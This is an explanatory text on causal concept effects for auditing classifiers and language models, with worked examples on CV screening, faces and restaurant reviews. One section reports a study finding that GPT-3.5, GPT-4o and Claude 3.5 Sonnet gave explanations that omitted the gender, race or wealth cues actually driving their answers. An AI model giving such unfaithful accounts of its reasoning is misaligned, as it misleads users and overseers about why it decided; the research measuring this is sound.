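Suppose a language model scores job applications, and someone replaces the man's name on each one with a woman's. The score rises by 0.4 on half the applications, which are all for nursing jobs, and falls by 0.4 on the rest, which are all for construction jobs. The CaCE of the name is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0, the same as for a model that ignores names.

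Real models show a similar pattern. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) found that language models tended to recommend men for construction jobs and women for personal care jobs. The averages were also skewed, with women's share of callbacks ranging from 1.4% for one model to 87.3% for another.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) is closer to the case of a zero average. It tested each CV with 40 Indian men's names and 40 Indian women's names and found no overall difference in scores, but scores did differ for some combinations of model and job. Some of these differences may be due to chance. The audit analysed qualifications in 56 such combinations, and testing that many at the 5% level would produce about three false positives.

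### Individual and conditional concept effects

Abraham and colleagues define the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) for an input x_u that arose from a state of affairs u, such as one diner's evening at a restaurant:

ICaCE(x_u, c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x_u)

The expectation is the model's average output over the reviews this diner might have written if the concept had been c′. f(x_u) is the model's output for the review the diner did write.

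A conditional concept effect averages only over inputs that share some property Z, such as the type of job. In the class-conditional effect, for example, Z is the true class. If changing the concept doesn't alter Z, the weighted average of these effects is CaCE. The effects depend on the choice of Z. Splitting the applications by job gives effects of +0.4 and −0.4, but splitting them by the applicant's home town might give zero in every town. When nobody knows which property matters, methods such as the one in *Causal Clustering for Conditional Average Treatment Effects Estimation and Subgroup Discovery* (2025) search the data for subgroups with different effects.

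Even a very detailed Z may not determine the individual effect. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out that units with identical measured properties can still respond differently. Two photographs of a parked van could match in every pixel even though only one of the vans hides a bicycle. Removing the van from each street would then raise the bicycle score for only one of them.

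CaCE is the average of the individual effects over all inputs, so an average over only the inputs that contain the concept can differ from it. Suppose half of all streets are busy, and cars appear on 90% of the busy streets and 10% of the quiet ones. A car adds 0.02 to the bicycle score on a busy street and 0.08 on a quiet one, so CaCE is 0.05. But removing the cars from the photographs that contain one lowers the score by only 0.026 on average, because most of those photographs show busy streets. To get 0.05, an analyst must also add cars to the photographs without one and average over both groups.

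### What stays the same when the concept changes

Abraham and colleagues hold the diner's situation fixed but average over ways of writing about it. Suppose a diner with a rude waiter is equally likely to write a calm review, which the model rates at two stars, or a furious one, which it rates at one. With a friendly waiter, the average rating would be 4.5. The individual effect is this average minus the rating of the review the diner actually wrote, so it is 2.5 stars for the calm review and 3.5 for the furious one. Setting the service to bad, which it already was, has an effect of −0.5 for the calm review and +0.5 for the furious one, because the average rating with a rude waiter is 1.5. These differences cancel out over many reviews but remain in the effect for any single review.

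Toker and colleagues avoid this noise because their synthetic benchmark fixes every source of randomness. Setting a concept to the value it already has reproduces the original text, so the effect is exactly zero. They note that letting the language model choose its words at random would bring some of the noise back.

Nobody can hold constant the randomness in how a person writes. In CEBaB, the restaurant review benchmark, the reference effect for a review usually depends on one worker's edit, and the edits were often large. Their size, measured in characters and divided by the length of the longer text, clustered around 0.28 and 0.77.

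The 176 pairs of edits made to the same review with the same goal give some idea of how much the choice of editor matters. In the 132 pairs where both edits had a majority rating, the two ratings usually differed by at most one star. Abraham and colleagues conclude that editing noise has no major impact on the ratings.

That is reasonable for averages, but one star is a lot for a single review. Changing the service from bad to good shifts readers' ratings by about one star on average, so a different editor could change the measured effect on one review by as much as the concept's typical effect. Some of the disagreement comes from the raters rather than the editors. Running BERT on both edits would show how much its output varies between them.

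Some concepts are hard to change without changing something else. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that only 10% of edits to a CV's length passed a quality check. Condensing each job to one sentence also removed information that an employer would want. None of the edits to the applicant's implied age passed, because changing the dates also changed the amount of work experience.

Several cues may also signal the same concept. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different cues for the same demographic group led to different average outcomes. It adds that averages don't show whether two cues change a model's behaviour on the same prompts. For example, two cues could both have an average effect of zero even if one changes every answer and the other changes none.

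### Measuring the error of an estimate

The ICaCE error compares a method's estimates with the reference effects from edit pairs. Abraham and colleagues calculate it with three different distances:

- **L2 distance:** the length of the difference between the two vectors, which depends on both size and direction.
- **Cosine distance:** one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which depends only on direction.
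- **Norm difference:** the difference between the vectors' lengths, which depends only on size.

Suppose an edit changes the probabilities of "negative", "neutral" and "positive" by (−0.4, 0, +0.4). Four possible estimates would score as follows:

| Estimate | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 0, +0.2), half the size | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| (−0.4, +0.4, 0), wrong class rises | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.36 |
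| (+0.4, 0, −0.4), opposite | 1.13 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.04 |
| (0, 0, 0), no effect | 0.57 | undefined | 0.57 | undefined |

The norm difference ignores direction, so it gives a perfect score to an estimate that has the right magnitude but points the opposite way. Cosine distance ignores magnitude and would give a perfect score to an estimate a hundred times too small. Toker and colleagues report the mean of the three distances, which simplifies comparisons but hides which kind of error a method makes.

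Abraham and colleagues also define an error for the average effect, but they don't use it to test methods. This error can differ greatly from the error on single inputs. For the job applications, a method that always estimates zero has no error on the average effect but an error of 0.4 on every application.

Each reference effect comes from a single edit, so even a perfect estimate of ICaCE would show some error against it. If two equally likely edits would get four and five stars, the correct expectation is 4.5, half a star from either one.

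### Checking a language model's explanation of its answer

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models explain their own answers truthfully. It uses individual effects because each explanation is about one particular question.

In one paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job. It chose applicant A, a man, in 26% of 100 responses. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it chose A in 70%. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

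Swapping the genders back would lower A's share by the same 44 points. In a dataset containing both versions of the question, the average effect of a swap on A's chances would therefore be zero. Matton and colleagues avoid this by measuring how far the whole distribution of answers moves, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ_y P′(y) · ln(P′(y) / P(y))

P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, and P′(y) is its probability after the edit. The divergence is zero if the edit leaves these probabilities unchanged and positive otherwise, so effects in opposite directions cannot cancel. For the nursing question it is about 0.42. If a concept has several alternative values, the concept's effect on the question is the average divergence over those values.

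The experiments tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions that invite social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. GPT-4o identified the concepts in each question and wrote edited versions that removed a concept. For the stereotype questions, it also wrote versions that swapped a concept between the two people in the question. Each model then answered every version 50 times.

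Fifty answers are not many. With three possible answers, two samples of 50 from the same distribution would have an average divergence of about 0.04. If an answer appeared only after the edit, the divergence would be infinite. Matton and colleagues therefore fit one Bayesian hierarchical model to all the questions in a dataset:

ln(P(y) / P(y₀)) = α + β · I, with β ~ N(0, σ_K)

Here y₀ is a baseline answer, and I is 1 for an edited question and 0 for the original. The coefficient β is the effect of one edit on one answer, and σ_K is the typical size of these effects for concepts in category K, such as identity. If edits in a category rarely change any answers, σ_K is small, and the model treats an isolated large change as mostly noise. The mean of β is zero because the same kind of edit can shift answers in different directions.

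This pooling works best if the concepts in a category have effects of similar size. For the stereotype questions, Matton and colleagues merged 40 categories into three, so "identity" covers race, gender, wealth and disability. Pooling would work less well for a model that responds strongly to one of these but not to the others.

They also had GPT-4o judge how often each model's explanations implied that a concept had mattered. For each question, faithfulness is the correlation across concepts between this rate and the measured effect. A second hierarchical model combines the correlations from all the questions. The table gives the results with 90% credible intervals.

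| Model | Stereotype questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Matton and colleagues were surprised that GPT-3.5, the least advanced model, had the highest scores. The intervals overlap so much that this could be chance. The models' order stayed the same when the researchers resampled the 30 stereotype questions, but resampling the same questions adds no new evidence.

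The results for single questions are more informative. One question describes a rich man double-checking an oven's temperature and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asks who is incompetent. "Cited" is the share of explanations that implied the concept mattered.

| Concept | GPT-3.5 effect | Cited | GPT-4o effect | Cited | Claude effect | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
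| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had almost no effect on its answers, and never cited their wealth, which had a large effect. All three models nearly always answered "undetermined" to the original question. When the edit removed references to the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models avoid judging people when a question mentions social identity, even though their explanations give only the ambiguity as the reason.

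The effect was even larger for a question about who was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o chose the person asking about prices 95% of the time when the question gave no race or gender, but only 8% of the time when it described the person as a White woman. It chose the person more than three times as often when they were described as a Black man than as a White woman. Its explanations never mentioned race or gender.

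The correlation summarizes such results poorly. Claude's three effects in the table all round to 0.03, yet its faithfulness score for the question is 0.45, so the score must depend on differences too small to mean much. On another question, GPT-4o scored 0.80 even though it always cited a concept with an effect of 0.03. The separate effects and citation rates are more useful. On one medical question, the patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never cited it.

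### The probability of sufficiency

Users often want to know whether a change in a concept would change the model's decision. Bjøru and colleagues answer this with the probability of sufficiency, a quantity from Pearl's work on causation:

PS = P(ŷ would be y′ under do(C = c′) | C = c, ŷ = y)

Here ŷ is the predicted label. For a classifier that labels faces "young" or "old", PS could be the probability that grey hair would change the label to "old", among people without grey hair whom the classifier labels "young".

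This differs from a mean difference because it counts changes in one direction only. Among faces without grey hair, the two are related as follows:

change in the share labelled "old" = P(young) · PS(young → old) − P(old) · PS(old → young)

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 such faces "young" and 200 "old". Adding grey hair changes 100 labels from "young" to "old" and 100 from "old" to "young". The mean difference is zero, but PS is 0.125 for the change from "young" to "old" and 0.5 for the change from "old" to "young".

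Bjøru and colleagues used an image generator to add grey hair to celebrity photographs and calculated PS for the change from "young" to "old":

| Group | Faces | PS |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,505 | 0.318 |
| Men | 519 | 0.580 |
| Men with glasses | 43 | 0.814 |
| Women | 986 | 0.181 |
| Women with glasses | 15 | 0.400 |

The difference between men and women is large. The result for women with glasses is much less certain because it is based on only 15 labels, 6 of which changed.

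A higher PS doesn't necessarily mean the concept has a larger effect on the classifier's score, because PS counts only changes of label. The men in this dataset may have started closer to the boundary between "young" and "old". The generator could also be partly responsible, since Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that its images with grey hair were of poorer quality.

They also compared PS with TCAV, a score based on directions in a model's activations, on a classifier of attractiveness. Replacing a big nose with a smaller one was sufficient to change the label to "attractive" for 57% of the young women and 15% of the young men whom the classifier had labelled unattractive. The corresponding TCAV scores were nearly the same, at 0.745 and 0.714. TCAV measures the effect of only a tiny step in the activations, so it can miss differences in how often a full change in the concept changes the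 label.

### Why the answer is sometimes an interval

Changing a person's age is harder than changing their hair colour, because an older person might also have grey hair. To predict the classifier's label after the age change, an analyst has to know whether this particular person would have gone grey, and they cannot fully determine that from the data.

Suppose 5% of young people and 25% of old people have grey hair. Each person belongs to one of four types: always grey, never grey, grey only when old, or grey only when young. If t is the share who are grey only when young, the data require these shares:

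- always grey: 0.05 − t
- grey only when old: 0.20 + t
- never grey: 0.75 − t

Any t from 0 to 0.05 fits the data equally well. For a young person without grey hair, the probability of being grey if old is (0.20 + t) / 0.95, which is between 0.21 and 0.26. To get a single number, the analyst has to add an assumption. For example, if nobody's grey hair disappears with age, t is 0 and the probability is 0.21.

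Bjøru and colleagues make assumptions of this kind. In their model, a person's hair colour depends on age and gender, which allows 16 possible types. They give only five of these a probability above zero. A fully specified model sets all such probabilities and gives exact answers, while a partially specified model leaves some open and gives an interval covering every possibility consistent with the data.

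For one photograph of a young woman, their fully specified model gave a probability of 0.121 that the classifier would label her "old" if she were old. Without the extra assumptions, the interval was 0.121 to 0.138. They also tried sampling her hair colour and glasses from what is typical for older women, which gave 0.137 but ignored what the photograph shows about her. In the example with four types, this is like using 0.25 instead of 0.21, which ignores that a person who isn't grey when young is less likely to be a type that goes grey.

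Some intervals are wider. For a young person with grey hair, the probability of still being grey if old is (0.05 − t) / 0.05, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Bjøru and colleagues warn that for rare cases like this, two models that both fit the data can give opposite explanations, each with complete certainty. The average effect of age avoids this problem because it depends only on the 5% and the 25%, not on t.

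## Direct and indirect effects when one concept causes another

Ageing turns hair grey, so a measure of age's effect on a classifier can either include or exclude the classifier's response to grey hair. The total effect includes everything that follows from changing a concept. A direct effect excludes whatever passes through a chosen mediator, such as grey hair, and an indirect effect includes only that part. Papers on concept effects use the same name for estimates of different effects.

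### A worked example

Suppose a model scores CVs, and its output is the probability that an applicant deserves an interview. The concept G is 1 on a man's CV and 0 on a woman's. The mediator M is 1 if the applicant has managed a team. In this invented labour market, gender affects people's careers: 80% of applicants would have managed a team under do(G = 1), and 30% under do(G = 0). There are no confounders. The model's average outputs f(g, m) are:

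| | Has not managed a team (M = 0) | Has managed a team (M = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Woman (G = 0) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Man (G = 1) | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Let M(g) be the management record that a person would have under do(G = g), and let M\*(g) be the record of someone drawn at random from the population under do(G = g). Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, defines all but the last of these effects:

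| Effect of G | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E[f(1, M(1))] − E[f(0, M(0))] | 0.78 − 0.32 = 0.46 |
| Controlled direct, M = 0 | f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Controlled direct, M = 1 | f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Natural direct | E[f(1, M(0))] − E[f(0, M(0))] | 0.48 − 0.32 = 0.16 |
| Natural indirect | E[f(0, M(1))] − E[f(0, M(0))] | 0.52 − 0.32 = 0.20 |
| Interventional indirect | E[f(1, M\*(1))] − E[f(1, M\*(0))] | 0.78 − 0.48 = 0.30 |

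For the total effect, the average score if every applicant were a man would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If every applicant were a woman, it would be 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32.

To measure a controlled direct effect, we give everyone the same management record, so there is one effect for each value of M. For the natural direct effect, we give each person the record they would have as a woman and change only the gender on the CV. In Pearl's example, a drug helps a patient only in combination with aspirin, and the patient takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The drug's natural direct effect is zero because the patient takes no aspirin without the drug. If everyone has to take aspirin, the drug's controlled direct effect is not zero.

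The natural indirect effect leaves "woman" on the CV and changes the management record to what it would have been for a man.

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 0.36, which is 0.10 less than the total effect. The difference comes from an interaction between the two concepts, because having managed a team adds 0.4 to a woman's score and 0.6 to a man's. Changing G from 0 to 1 raises the share of people who have managed a team by 50 percentage points, so the extra 0.2 contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Neither natural effect includes this contribution, because each changes only one of the concepts. A linear model has no interaction, so the two effects add up to the total.

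Some authors count the interaction as part of the indirect effect. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) defines the natural indirect effect with G held at its new value. This gives 0.30, whereas Pearl's definition gives 0.20.

The interventional indirect effect in the table also holds G at its new value. It follows Vansteelandt and Daniel (2016), *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, and replaces each person's record with a random draw. This does not change the averages when there is a single mediator and no confounders, but it helps when there are several mediators. For example, *Childhood adversity and gestational diabetes* examines how much of the risk of diabetes in pregnancy would disappear if women with a difficult childhood had the same distribution of body mass index as women without one. Answering this does not require knowing what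 any particular woman's body mass index would have been. With interventional effects, the total effect splits into a direct effect, an indirect effect for each mediator, and a remainder for the interactions that involve the mediators.

### One formula, several effects

Goyal et al., Gat et al. and Toker et al. use the same formula for CaCE, but what it measures depends on the underlying structural model.

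In the model that Goyal and colleagues use, the intervention changes only one concept, so M keeps its original value. If half of the CVs are men's, 55% of all CVs show management experience, and the effect of G is 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.21. This is less than half the total effect, and it also differs from the natural direct effect. It equals 0.16 plus 0.10 times the share of men, so it ranges from 0.16 to 0.26.

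With this definition, an analyst doesn't have to know whether cycle lanes attract bicycles or cyclists get lanes built. The result is 0.21 either way, because the definition uses only how often the two concepts occur together. The adjustment formula also gives 0.21 if the adjusted variables include M.

| Work | What happens to M when G changes | Effect of G in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | It keeps its observed value | 0.21 |
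| CEBaB's human editors | They try to leave it as it was | 0.21 |
| Toker and colleagues | It takes the value that their causal model gives it | 0.46 |
| Gat and colleagues, mediators free | A language model may change it while editing | 0.46, if the language model changes it as often as it should |
| Gat and colleagues, mediators fixed | The language model has to leave it alone | 0.21 |

A concept's direct and total effects are the same when none of the concepts causes another. This may be roughly true of the four aspects in CEBaB, the restaurant review benchmark, since Toker and colleagues describe its causal graph as having no hierarchy. But if slow service lets the food go cold, an edit that changes only the service leaves out the part of its total effect that comes through the food.

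When one concept causes another, an estimator can seem inaccurate simply because the benchmark measures a different effect. A method that correctly finds a direct effect of 0.21 would have an error of 0.25 against a total effect of 0.46. The ranking of concepts can also change. If a professional certificate adds 0.30 to every score, it ranks above gender when the analyst holds M fixed and below gender when M can change, so a method that is order-faithful under one definition would fail under the other.

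### Auditing a CV-screening model

An auditor who suspects the model of discriminating against women has to choose among these numbers. Pearl quotes *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, a 1996 ruling in which a US appeals court asked whether an employer would have taken "the same action had the employee been of a different race" (or sex, or age) with everything else the same. On Pearl's reading, defendants have to show that sex or race has no direct influence on hiring, even if it influences hiring through qualifications.

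By that standard, the total effect of 0.46 is too large, because 0.30 of it comes from the difference in management experience. The direct effect to use depends on which applicants are in question. A woman who has managed a team would score 0.3 higher if her CV said she was a man, and a woman who hasn't would score 0.1 higher. The average over all the women is the natural direct effect, 0.16, and the average over all applicants is 0.21. An auditor who reports only an average would understate how much the model penalises women with management experience.

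Pearl also argues that direct effects carry over better from one population to another. A contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. The pill's total effect therefore depends on how many women would otherwise become pregnant, whereas its direct effect reflects a stable biological relationship. In the CV example, the controlled direct effects carry over, but the natural direct effect depends partly on the population. If the share of women who have managed a team rose from 30% to 80%, the natural direct effect would rise from 0.16 to 0.26 without any change in the model.

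Holding other concepts fixed can also hide discrimination. Suppose a model's score doesn't depend on the applicant's stated gender but drops for any CV that mentions a women's hockey team. If the auditor changes the stated gender and leaves the hockey team in, the score stays the same, so the direct effect is zero. A path-specific effect can capture this discrimination by counting only the causal routes that the auditor selects. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* defines it as the effect of changing gender along the selected routes while keeping its original value along the others. The auditor could include the route through hockey and exclude the one through management experience. Whether that exclusion is justified depends on a judgement about the job and how people get promoted, which a causal graph can't settle.

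The indirect effect helps predict what a policy would do. Pearl considers a ban on asking applicants about their gender. If nothing else on the CV reveals gender, the remaining gap between men and women is the indirect effect. In the example, the gap would be 0.20 if the model then scored everyone as it now scores women, and 0.30 if it scored everyone as it now scores men.

The synthetic CVs of Toker and colleagues show why an audit needs more than a total effect. In their equations, gender affects an applicant's true quality only through education. But the CVs also state the applicant's gender, so a model can respond to it directly. Changing gender moved the outputs of a fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 by 0.361 on average, close to the true effect of 0.369, but moved those of GPT-4o by only 0.208. Toker and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's post-training made it less sensitive to demographic concepts.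 Neither figure separates the model's response to the stated gender from its response to the education that changed with it.

One could answer that question with the same data. According to the equations, changing the gender does not change education in about 60% of cases, and gender affects the other concepts only through education. In those cases, the two CVs were written to differ only in the stated gender, so the difference between their scores is a direct effect of gender.

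### What each effect requires

In medicine, a randomized trial is enough to measure the total effect. The natural direct effect is much harder to measure. Pearl explains that it requires giving patients the drug while keeping their aspirin intake at the level it would have been without the drug. Finding that level means observing the same patients untreated, which is rarely possible.

With a classifier, however, an auditor can measure the natural direct effect by editing CVs. A woman's CV already shows M(0), the record she has as a woman, so the auditor can change the gender, leave the record alone, and run the model on both versions. The natural direct effect is the average difference across the women's CVs. The auditor doesn't need to assume anything about why fewer women have managed a team, but the edit must change only gender. Doing the same with all the CVs gives the quantity that Goyal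 and colleagues define.

The total effect is harder to estimate because it depends on the record each woman would have had as a man, which can't be determined from her CV or the model. The auditor needs a causal model of careers, or data in which nothing confounds gender with the rest of the CV. With unconfounded data, the total effect is the difference between men's and women's average scores, 0.46. This difference is ConExp, the correlational baseline, which is the right estimate here even though it was badly wrong for cars and bicycles.

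If editing is impossible, Pearl shows how to get the natural direct effect from observed data. In the simplest case, the formula is:

Σₘ [E(f | G = 1, M = m) − E(f | G = 0, M = m)] · P(M = m | G = 0)

In the example, this is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.16. The formula requires that no unrecorded variable influences both the management record and the score. Recording such a confounder solves the problem unless the concept of interest influences the confounder. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) cites a proof that, in most settings, the natural effects cannot be identified when the concept influences a confounder of this kind.

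In the CV equations of Toker and colleagues, for example, education affects work experience, which affects both professional certificates and quality. To isolate the part of education's effect that goes through certificates alone, an analyst would have to combine the work experience a person has with a doctorate and the certificates the same person would have had without one. Those certificates depend on the work experience the person would have had without the doctorate. Data on real applicants would show only one of these two careers, just as data on faces could not show the same person's hair at both a young and an old age.

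Interventional effects avoid this by drawing the certificates at random from people without a doctorate, so they need only the distribution of certificates in that group. Vansteelandt and Daniel propose them partly for this reason. The result describes a shift in a population, so it would suit a question about an employer's overall hiring better than a complaint from one applicant.

### Mediation analysis inside a network

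Rountree and colleagues use the same decomposition both to train and to analyse a model. In their Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net), the mediators are the model's internal representations of concepts, which lie between its input and its output.

CCW-Net keeps an existing network frozen up to its last internal layer, Z. A new encoder turns Z into one vector Mⱼ for each concept. The vector's length indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can encode how it appears. An attention layer, which takes a weighted mix of these vectors, then computes the output Ŷ:

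X → Z → M → Ŷ

The total effect of a change splits into a direct effect, an indirect effect for each concept, and a remainder for interactions among the concepts:

TE = DE + Σⱼ IEⱼ + IE_μ

The direct effect is zero because the input can affect the output only through the concept vectors. Ignorability holds for the same reason. Once someone sets the vectors, the output depends only on their values and on any random noise in the last layer, which is independent of everything before it. There can be no hidden confounder, however closely the concepts are related in the world. But this guarantee covers only effects inside the wrapper, and the encoder could still put information about climbing into the vector for diving.

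The training adds four penalties to the usual ones for wrong outputs and wrong concepts:

- **Necessity:** replacing the vector of an absent concept with one that represents its presence should not change the output.
- **Sufficiency:** the separate contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to the correct output.
- **Independence:** the separate contributions of all the concepts should add up to their joint contribution.
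- **Presence:** each concept that is present should contribute at least an equal share.

The necessity penalty is odd by CaCE's standard. If management experience affects a CV model's score, adding it to a CV that lacks it should raise the score, but this penalty would train the model not to respond to the addition.

Rountree and colleagues tested CCW-Net on three tasks. In one, an aircraft follows another, and the concepts are climbing, diving, and pointing its nose ahead of or behind the other aircraft. In another, a car drives around a track, and the concepts are going straight, left and right. The third is bird classification, where they set each attribute to absent in turn. For the flying and driving tasks, they compared groups of inputs whose labels differ by one swap, such as climbing for diving. They mixed concept vectors from the two groups and recorded how much the output changed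 as they switched each vector from one group to the other. The table shows the percentage of the effect that went through concepts labelled as present, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without the four penalties | Earlier type of concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.5 ± 2.2 | 88.1 ± 4.3 | 50.0 ± 6.2 |
| Driving | 89.8 ± 2.5 | 87.5 ± 4.9 | 33.1 ± 1.6 |
| Birds | not tested | 91.3 ± 0.3 | 41.6 ± 0.6 |

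Most of the improvement comes from the architecture. The penalties add 6 points for the aircraft and 2 for driving, and in both cases the confidence intervals with and without them overlap. The architecture has a particular advantage on the bird test because it trains the vectors of absent attributes to be close to zero, so setting them to exactly zero changes little.

The aircraft percentages measure each concept's effect only in comparisons where its own label stays the same. The 94.5% therefore means that when some other concept changes, very little of the effect passes through the vectors of absent concepts. It doesn't measure how much climbing affects the controls.

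On the driving task, where CCW-Net represented each concept by a single number, the high percentage came with lower accuracy. CCW-Net's mean squared error was 0.042, about 28 times that of the earlier model, although both could complete the track. Using 16 numbers per concept and a wider encoder reduced the error to 0.0025, but the share of the effect that went through present concepts fell to 75%.

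The best evidence that the penalties work comes from a placebo concept, which Rountree and colleagues added to the aircraft task. The penalties reduced the share of the measured effect that went through the placebo from 98% to 28%, which is still a lot for a concept that should have no effect. Wrong labels in the training data caused a similar problem. When 10% of the aircraft labels were wrong, the share that went through present concepts fell from 97% to 72% in a version with a wider encoder. That version's accuracy at recognising whether the nose pointed ahead or behind fell only from 96.4% to 96.2%, so checking how well the model recognises concepts would not have revealed the problem.

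## Estimation by generating counterfactual inputs

The most direct way to estimate a concept effect is to create the missing input. An analyst who has a photograph with a car makes a version without it, runs the classifier on both and subtracts one score from the other. The average over many photographs is an estimate of CaCE:

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ with C = 1) − f(xᵢ with C = 0)]

One input in each pair can be real, or the analyst can generate both. The method doesn't require access to the classifier's weights, and the same pairs work for any number of classifiers.

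Errors in the counterfactual pairs directly affect the estimate, and averaging over more pairs doesn't remove errors that mostly push it in one direction. For example, if edits meant to remove a car leave half of it in place, the estimate will probably be too small.

### The variational autoencoder of 2019

Goyal and colleagues generated their pairs with a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a list of numbers, the latent code z, and the decoder turns z back into an image. Both networks also receive the concept label and the class label, so z only has to record everything else, such as the position and width of a bar. They used the VAE in two ways:

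- **Dec-CaCE** draws a random z and decodes it twice, once with C = 1 and once with C = 0. It then compares the classifier's scores for the two generated images.
- **EncDec-CaCE** encodes a real image, flips the concept label and decodes the result. It compares the score of the real image with the score of the generated one.

EncDec-CaCE can explain the classifier's output for individual images, such as those it gets wrong. In one example, 95% of the women and 5% of the men in the classifier's training data wore glasses. Given a photograph of someone with glasses, the classifier put the probability that it showed a woman at 0.88. After the VAE removed the glasses, the probability fell to 0.40, so the estimated effect for that photograph was 0.48.

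The table compares the two estimates with the true effects. The training-data column again gives the percentage of each class that had the concept.

| Concept | Training data | True effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60/40 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| | 99/50 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| | 98/2 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| | 99/1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Pasted object | 60/40 | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.078 |
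| | 99/50 | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 |
| | 95/5 | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 |
| | 99/1 | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 |
| Blond hair (StarGAN reference) | 60/40 | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.050 |
| | 99/50 | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.174 |
| | 95/5 | 0.468 | 0.479 | 0.474 |
| | 98/2 | 0.448 | 0.537 | 0.440 |
| | 99/1 | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 |

For the bars and the pasted objects, Dec-CaCE is always within about 0.06 of the true effect, far closer than the correlational baseline, ConExp. EncDec-CaCE is only about half the true effect in the most biased datasets. Goyal and colleagues don't explain why, but the latent code of a real picture may still contain some information about the bar's colour, which would make the decoder repaint the bar only partly. For the coloured digits, both estimates are within 0.005 of the true effect in all seven datasets.

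For blond hair, EncDec-CaCE looks like the better method, but the StarGAN reference values are themselves estimates. Goyal and colleagues calculated them the same way as EncDec-CaCE, by comparing each real face with an edited copy, so the two sets of estimates could agree because they have similar errors.

### Two diagnostic tests

An analyst normally doesn't know the true effect, so Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on the generator. The first measures the effect of the class itself, which must be large. On the coloured digits, they changed the digit and found an average effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2 for ten classes. The second is a negative control, a dummy label that they gave each image at random with probability 0.5. Its estimated effect was 0.003, close to the correct value of zero.

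They say that failing these tests suggests an estimate is badly wrong, but passing them doesn't prove it right. The dummy test is especially easy to pass because the label is unrelated to everything in the image. The test would be harder if the label were more common on red digits, because a generator that confused the label with the colour would repaint the digit when the label changed, and the estimate would no longer be near zero.

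### How a generator can copy the confounding

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a VAE is vulnerable to confounding and might generate cars when asked for bicycles. A more accurate VAE wouldn't necessarily solve this. Suppose a generator receives only the car label and perfectly learns the distribution of photographs given that label. Its images with C = 1 then have the same mix of contents as real photographs with cars, including their many bicycles. The average score of these images is E[f(X) | C = 1], so Dec-CaCE equals ConExp. For the 1,000 street photographs described earlier, Dec-CaCE would be 0.69 instead of 0.05.

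If the generator also receives the class label L, a perfect version of Dec-CaCE gives

Σₗ {E[f(X) | C = 1, L = l] − E[f(X) | C = 0, L = l]} · P(L = l)

This is the adjustment formula with the class as the only adjusted variable. For a bicycle classifier it gives the correct answer, 0.05, as long as nothing else that affects the score tends to appear with cars. In the experiments with bars, digits and pasted objects, the concept was correlated with the class by design, and the VAE received the class label. Those experiments show that the VAE can learn the images well enough, but they don't test it on unlabelled confounders.

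In a more recent example, *DoubleGen* (Luedtke and Fukumizu, 2025) aims to generate celebrity photographs as they would look if everyone smiled. In its training data, 65% of the smiling faces were labelled as women, compared with 52% of the others. An ordinary diffusion model trained only on smiling faces therefore generates too many women, as well as too much lipstick and makeup. If we compared its images with those from a second model trained only on unsmiling faces, even a perfect classifier of women that ignored smiles would appear to respond to smiling, with an effect of 0.65 − 0.52 = 0.13.

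Their remedy changes the quantity that the model minimises in training. It uses two helper models, both based on 31 labelled attributes. One predicts the probability p that a face with given attributes x is smiling, and the other generates a smiling face ỹ with those attributes. If ℓ is the usual training loss and y the real photograph, each face contributes

1[smiling] · (ℓ(y) − ℓ(ỹ)) / p(x) + ℓ(ỹ)

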